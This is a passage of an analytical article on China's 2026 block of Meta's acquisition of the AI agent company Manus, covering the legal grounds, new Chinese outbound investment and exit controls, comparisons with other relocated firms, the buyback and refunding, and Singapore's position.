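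Lawyers disagree about whether the catalogue covers Manus. Withers thinks officials probably classed the agent's reasoning engine under an entry for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. But Morgan Lewis says China added that entry in 2020 to cover recommendation algorithms, and that the catalogue still had no specific entry for language models, generative AI or agents after a July 2025 update. Chambers points out that the controls on speech technology and AI interfaces apply only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Manus, a general agent that ran on Claude and sold mainly abroad, does not fit either description well.

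Officials wanted to reverse the change of ownership, but export and data rules do not allow that even after a clear breach, according to O'Melveny. Merger control does allow it, but the competition regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. The security review did not require a listed technology or a public explanation.

### Four possible grounds for the ban

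Zhou, a lawyer at the firm JunHe in Beijing, infers four concerns behind the decision.

Zhou locates Manus's value in its algorithms, system architecture and method of coordinating several models, all developed largely in China. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, noted that Manus had no large model of its own and worked on top of Western ones. This narrows the Chinese claim but doesn't defeat it, because competitors outside China could buy access to Claude too. Meta was therefore paying mostly for the software around the model, the people who could improve it and the customers. China has a good claim to have produced the first version and the core team, but less of a claim to the customers, nearly all of them abroad, or to the work done after the move.

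Zhou's second ground is data. Manus reportedly relied on large amounts of user, operating and training data connected to China, and Chinese law restricts the export of personal and "important" data. This is the least convincing of his four grounds on the public evidence. Manus's main markets were abroad, and a person familiar with the Benchmark deal said the company kept its data outside China. Its older product, Monica, had a Chinese version, so some domestic data existed, but nobody has shown that Meta would have received it.

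The third is substance over form, the principle that regulators should look at where a business really comes from and ignore where it is registered. This fits the facts well, since the founders and about 40 core engineers had worked in China until a few months before the sale, and Chinese investors still held shares. But the principle has no obvious limit. Engineers keep their training for life, and Chambers admits that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough. A founder who left five years ago has no clear way to know whether the principle still applies.

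Zhou argues that China wants to protect its position in advanced AI and saw the deal as a major American company acquiring a representative Chinese one. Manus had only about 100 employees, so its loss alone would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries, and the precedent probably mattered more. Morgan Lewis argues that a successful sale would have given other founders a template for avoiding the review. Zhang had made a similar point before the ban.

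### Whether China objects to relocation itself

Chinese officials have consistently said that they support companies expanding abroad. MOFCOM repeated this when it announced the inquiry, and by 2 April it was saying that companies must follow Chinese law and "due procedure". Minghao Sun, a technology policy consultant, argues in Asia Times that China accepts a foreign headquarters as long as the company does not transfer its core technology, data and intellectual property. Sun cites ByteDance, which built TikTok into a worldwide business from Singapore but kept its main operations and talent tied to China.

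The timing partly supports Sun. Chinese authorities announced no action when Butterfly Effect moved its founders and core engineers in mid-2025, but they opened an inquiry within ten days of the sale to Meta. By Sun's own test, though, the company had already crossed the line when it moved its core work to Singapore. Officials seem more likely to have tolerated the transfer, or paid it little attention, until an American buyer appeared. Any official approval of the move would help the founders answer an accusation of illegal export, but it would help much less with the security review, because it would not amount to approval of a new owner.

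### New rules on money, technology and people

China has since extended its controls to earlier in a company's move abroad. In April, Bloomberg reported that officials had told promising AI companies to refuse American capital in future funding rounds unless the government approved it (cited in Lim and Loo, 2026, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*). Withers names ByteDance and the model developer Moonshot AI among the companies affected. The exact scope of the reported instruction is unclear because it is not a published rule.

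The securities regulator had already begun to discourage offshore holding companies. In March it confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle theirs before listing in Hong Kong. In the first quarter of 2026 it reportedly cleared only one listing through an offshore parent, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025.

On 1 June the government announced new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that companies need approval to transfer or use export-controlled goods, technologies, services and related data abroad. The rules also cover services such as sending technical experts abroad or training people there, and let officials review overseas investments and transfers for national security, according to *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key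 Tech Sectors* (China Money Network, 2026).

The security review is the important addition for a company like Butterfly Effect because officials could now examine the move to Singapore itself, before any foreign buyer appeared. An approval rule tied to the export catalogue might not cover an AI agent. It is hard to predict how often officials will use the review. Liu Tingting, a lawyer who advises Chinese companies going abroad, told Lim and Loo that the line was "not that clear" and expected AI companies to seek approval when in doubt.

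Travel rules followed in August and took effect on 15 September (IANS, *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’*, 2026). Officials may stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export controls or if their departure would affect the country's industrial or technological security, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The powers can extend to engineers, founders and specialists, according to *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026). In March, Xiao and Ji had reportedly received only guidance to stay. Under the new rules, officials could formally order a founder in the same position to stay on grounds of technological security, without first proving an export violation.

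## Whether the ban ended such moves, and which country gained

Chinese officials approved Butterfly Effect's move to Singapore in 2025, according to Semafor, but banned its sale to Meta the following April. Some founders and investors concluded that moving abroad no longer protects a Chinese-founded company from China. Others think it still can, and that Butterfly Effect handled its move badly.

### Whether the move or the sale was the offence

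Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, takes the first view. He told Semafor that founders used to assume a company "washed" through Singapore no longer had to follow China's requirements, and that Manus had proved them wrong. In July 2025, while the company was still closing its Chinese offices, The Star's column *Manus AI’s ‘de-China’ playbook is a trap* had warned of trouble.

Chris Chen, who runs the startup accelerator Future 500, argues in Asia Times (2026) that a company cannot escape Chinese jurisdiction by registering in Singapore while its core technology and talent remain in China. He describes a semiconductor founder who asked him to invest in a Singapore company that owned almost nothing, because the patents, product and team were all in China. This describes many startups well, but not Manus, whose core engineers were in Singapore when Meta bought it. The ban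 is more worrying for founders than Chen suggests, because it applied to a company that had mostly left China.

Grace Shao and Kyle Chan take the second view. Shao thinks the first warning sign was the hurried exit from China, just after the US Treasury asked questions about Benchmark. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, puts more weight on the sale to Meta, which came within months of the move. He called the sale "quite bold" and said that anyone in the industry would have known it risked angering Beijing.

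They disagree with Belani mainly about whether China objected to Manus's move or to its sale. A founder who leaves slowly and never sells to a large American company is fairly safe if the objection was to the sale, but still in danger if it was to the move. The Chinese authorities cited national security without explaining which of the two had threatened it, so the best available test is to compare Manus with other companies that moved. Most of the details below on Shein and ByteDance come from *The 'Singapore-washing' strategy starts to unwind* (Ang, 2026).

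| Company | When it moved | What stayed in China | Owners | American purchase | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen | 2022, to Los Angeles | Some developers, at first | Founders and investors; it asked Chinese funds to sell to Americans | None; American funds bought stakes | No reported action |
| Manus | Mid-2025, to Singapore | A Chinese company and an older product | Founders, Chinese funds, Benchmark | Meta bought all of it | Ban and forced reversal |
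| Shein | 2021, to Singapore | Nearly 10,000 suppliers | Founder and private investors | None | Scrutiny of its planned US listing |
| ByteDance | From about 2020, TikTok's international headquarters only | Parent company's main operations | Private shareholders, through a Cayman Islands parent | American investors took most of TikTok's US business in 2026 | Export controls on algorithms; no block on the US venture |

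Manus is the only one of the four that an American company bought outright, and the only one whose sale China reversed. HeyGen cut its Chinese ties at least as thoroughly as Manus did, and no punishment has been reported. ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture, which holds American users' data and trains the recommendation algorithm, but kept the rest of the company. This pattern favours Chan's explanation.

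Shein is a less direct comparison because it never sold itself to an American company and kept its supply chain in China, but it too has had to show loyalty. On 24 February 2026 its founder, Chris Xu, made a rare public appearance at a forum hosted by the Guangdong government, where he credited the province with Shein's growth and promised to invest more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) there. Shein hopes to list in Hong Kong after failing to do so in New York and London. Chan told Ang that Beijing seemed to be "demanding public support" from such founders. A company can therefore remain under Chinese pressure after moving abroad, even if it never sells itself to a foreign buyer.

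Xin Sun of King's College London told Ang in March that Singapore-washing was credible only for companies that fully cut their operational ties to China, and cited Manus as an example. China banned the sale seven weeks later. Sun may still be right about how Americans see such companies, but cutting those ties had counted against Manus in China.

Four cases can't prove which explanation is right, because the companies differ in too many other ways. HeyGen left before the AI boom, when its departure attracted much less attention. Shein sells clothes, whereas the sensitive asset in an AI company is its research capacity, including its engineers, as Kam (2026) points out in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*. None of the four is an AI company that left early, waited several years and then sold itself to a large American company. HeyGen could become one,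 and nobody knows how China would respond. So Chan's point about the buyer has better support than Shao's about the timing.

China's objections are not limited to companies with Chinese founders. In a later case, SoftBank of Japan had agreed to pay $5.4 billion for the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss company, but the Chinese authorities stopped the deal because it included operations in China, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the sale. Butterfly Effect did not have that option, since Meta was mainly buying the people and software that China wanted to keep.

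The sale probably provoked the ban. But China's new outbound investment rules let officials review the move itself, so Belani's warning applies better to a founder leaving now than it did to Butterfly Effect in 2025.

### How other Chinese AI companies reacted

The Information reported in the week of the ban that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, and DeepRoute.ai were considering giving up their offshore structures and incorporating in China. Semafor reported the same of StepFun, another developer of foundation models, and described all three companies as reacting to the Manus crackdown.

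The ban came too late to explain StepFun's decision to unwind its offshore structure. StepFun had converted its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April, more than three weeks before the ban, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* gives StepFun's reasons as a planned Hong Kong listing and heavy backing from state investors. The securities regulator was already putting pressure on offshore parents by March. The Information also attributes the other two cases to the regulator's attitude to listings. The Meta deal may still have had an indirect effect, since The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* says it helped prompt the regulator's warning.

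Moonshot gave up its offshore structure reluctantly. *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that the company first asked for an exemption, then told shareholders in May that it would begin dismantling its offshore parent. Moonshot had raised about $2.2 billion offshore from Alibaba, Tencent and others, and would have to renegotiate their rights. A full conversion is expensive and takes six to twelve months, according to Caixin. By July, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026).

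Moonshot and StepFun are weak evidence about relocation, because they had kept their headquarters in China all along and were changing the legal form of their parent companies to satisfy a listing regulator. Kam describes a Chinese AI startup, which she calls MicoMind, whose case is closer to that of Manus. MicoMind distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing warned founders about transferring talent.

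Other founders appear to have concluded they should leave sooner. DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* describes startups moving engineers and data centres abroad, and founders incorporating overseas from the first day so that they have no Chinese company to leave behind. Ang also reports that some are starting out as American companies to get venture capital and advanced computing. Neither article gives a number. Both describe the period when China was still reviewing the sale, so they show that some founders were already choosing not to start in China before the ban, not whether the ban increased their number.

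### How Meta gave Manus up

Meta did not fight the order in public. Semafor suggested that Meta might not want to risk its advertising revenue from China, worth billions of dollars a year. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. An internal memo said Meta was "sunsetting" Manus and told staff to move their work to Meta's own tools, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.

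Manus then needed a buyer. In May the founders had held early talks about raising some $1 billion from outside investors. By 19 June three of the original backers, HongShan, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cited The Information. The final price is not public. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the early investors had already received their profits from Meta, then raised new money to buy the shares back, and that Meta recovered its payment.

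On 11 August Manus told its users that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", and that some of them might lose data in the separation (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It formally resumed independent operation under its original founders on 1 September. Four weeks later it released Manus 2.0 for users abroad.

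Butterfly Effect announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, including the new money. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund joined it. The company was therefore worth about $3.5 billion before the new money, 75% more than the reported buyback price less than four months earlier. If the buyback went through at that price, the Chinese investors gained from a ban that might have ruined the company.

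Revenue helps explain the increase. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites an estimate that annual revenue reached about $500 million by June, up from $100 million when Meta bought the company. On these figures, the October investors valued Manus at about eight times its annual revenue, whereas Meta had paid about 20 times (about 16 counting usage fees and other income). The loss of American buyers under the ban could explain part of the gap, but Manus was larger by then and faced more competition, which may also have lowered the multiple.

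The company now operates in both China and Singapore. 可杨 (2026) reports in *Manus更新版本，发布智能助手Cue，并招募团队着手面向国内市场开发产品* that all 17 jobs the company advertised on the day of the funding announcement were in Beijing, and that it is building a product for China with Chinese model makers. Its overseas headquarters remains in Singapore, and Xiao has recently travelled between the two countries now that the travel restrictions have been lifted. In early December the company had a little over 100 employees in Singapore and was still operating in Japan and San Francisco. Butterfly Effect now looks more like a small ByteDance than like HeyGen, since it has mainly Chinese owners, a growing team in Beijing and an international base in Singapore.

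### Which country gained

China arguably gained because it kept a valuable company and showed that it could reverse a completed American purchase. The person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had achieved their aim and that the handling of Manus could guide them with other Chinese multinationals. The team is still productive, and under Meta its new work would have gone into an American product. Manus 2.0 runs on Cascade, the company's new system for managing its agents, which cut running costs by 32% compared with the previous system in one of the company's own tests, according to 凤凰网's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026).

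The October round also weakens one of the founders' original reasons for leaving, that China could not finance a company's later growth or give its investors a good exit. Lianhe Zaobao calls the round one of the largest so far for a Chinese AI application company. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had strong stock market debuts in Hong Kong in January. Founders today have better options in China than Xiao had in 2025. Manus may be a special case, though, because its investors knew that the government wanted the buyback to succeed.

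The United States lost less than the price of the deal suggests. By late September Meta had its own personal agent, Muse, and 凤凰网 presented Manus 2.0 as a challenger to it. Meta evidently did not need to own Manus to compete in agents. Meta had also worked with the Manus team for about five months before cutting the connection, and the order could not undo what Meta's staff had learned. Neither company has said whether any of that work influenced Muse.

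China's strategy could backfire by costing it talent, which matters more than one product. By June China had expanded its travel limits to require more researchers and executives at private AI companies to get government approval before going abroad, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026). These limits keep people in the country, at least for now, but they also give researchers already studying or working abroad a reason not to return, and students planning companies a reason to start them elsewhere.

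The limits can move jobs out of China. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave the country without telling the government, so these companies had to open offices in Singapore and hire local staff. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology giants offer people with doctorates in AI $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work in Singapore.

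A good test of this argument would compare how many leading researchers and founders left China, returned or stayed away before and after April 2026. Rules and anecdotes cannot settle it, and the effect on people now choosing where to study would take years to appear. American policy also limits what the United States can gain. Under the Treasury's proposed investment rule, an American fund might be unable to back a company in California if a Chinese citizen ran it. A founder who left early enough to avoid problems with China could still have trouble raising American money.

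On the evidence so far, China has made a modest gain. A fast-growing company now has Chinese owners, and China has more influence over where its founders build next, while Meta has its money back and an agent of its own. The gain would disappear if even a few similarly able founders started their companies abroad.

### Singapore's position

Singapore's government said nothing publicly about the ban for more than two months. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said that China had not broken any local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States. He added that it is up to a technology company's home government to decide whether the company may leave (China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026)). That is a sensible position for a small state that trades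 with both, but it means founders cannot expect Singapore to defend them against Beijing.

Chen argues that this will hurt Singapore's reputation, since genuinely Singaporean companies must now prove that they aren't Chinese businesses with a local address. He cites a 33.9% fall in the value of regional venture capital deals in 2025, to $6.3 billion. That fall came before the ban, so it is at most evidence that investors were already cautious. Yinglan Tan of the Singapore venture firm Insignia Ventures Partners told Semafor that investors must now ask how Beijing and Washington would each view a particular transaction, which is harder than checking where a company is registered.

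AI companies have kept coming to Singapore. OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to the country in May, a month after the ban, and Tencent has expanded there too. These companies want customers and engineers in the region and are not trying to change nationality, so the ban gives them little reason to stay away.

American chip controls may be a bigger threat to Singapore's neutrality. Kam warns that Singaporean firms can unknowingly help Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and computing services. Members of parliament were asking about this before the ban. In April, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, answered a question about an American indictment over the diversion of AI technology to China. The minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore enforces only its own laws but does not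 condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade another country's controls.

In November, American authorities stepped up their scrutiny of how Nvidia's computing power reaches China and summoned Nvidia's chief executive to a congressional hearing. Lianhe Zaobao reports that some analysts expect any tighter export controls to affect the wider data centre supply chain. Singapore would then have to show Washington that the companies it hosts, including those that moved there partly to get chips, are not passing them on to China.
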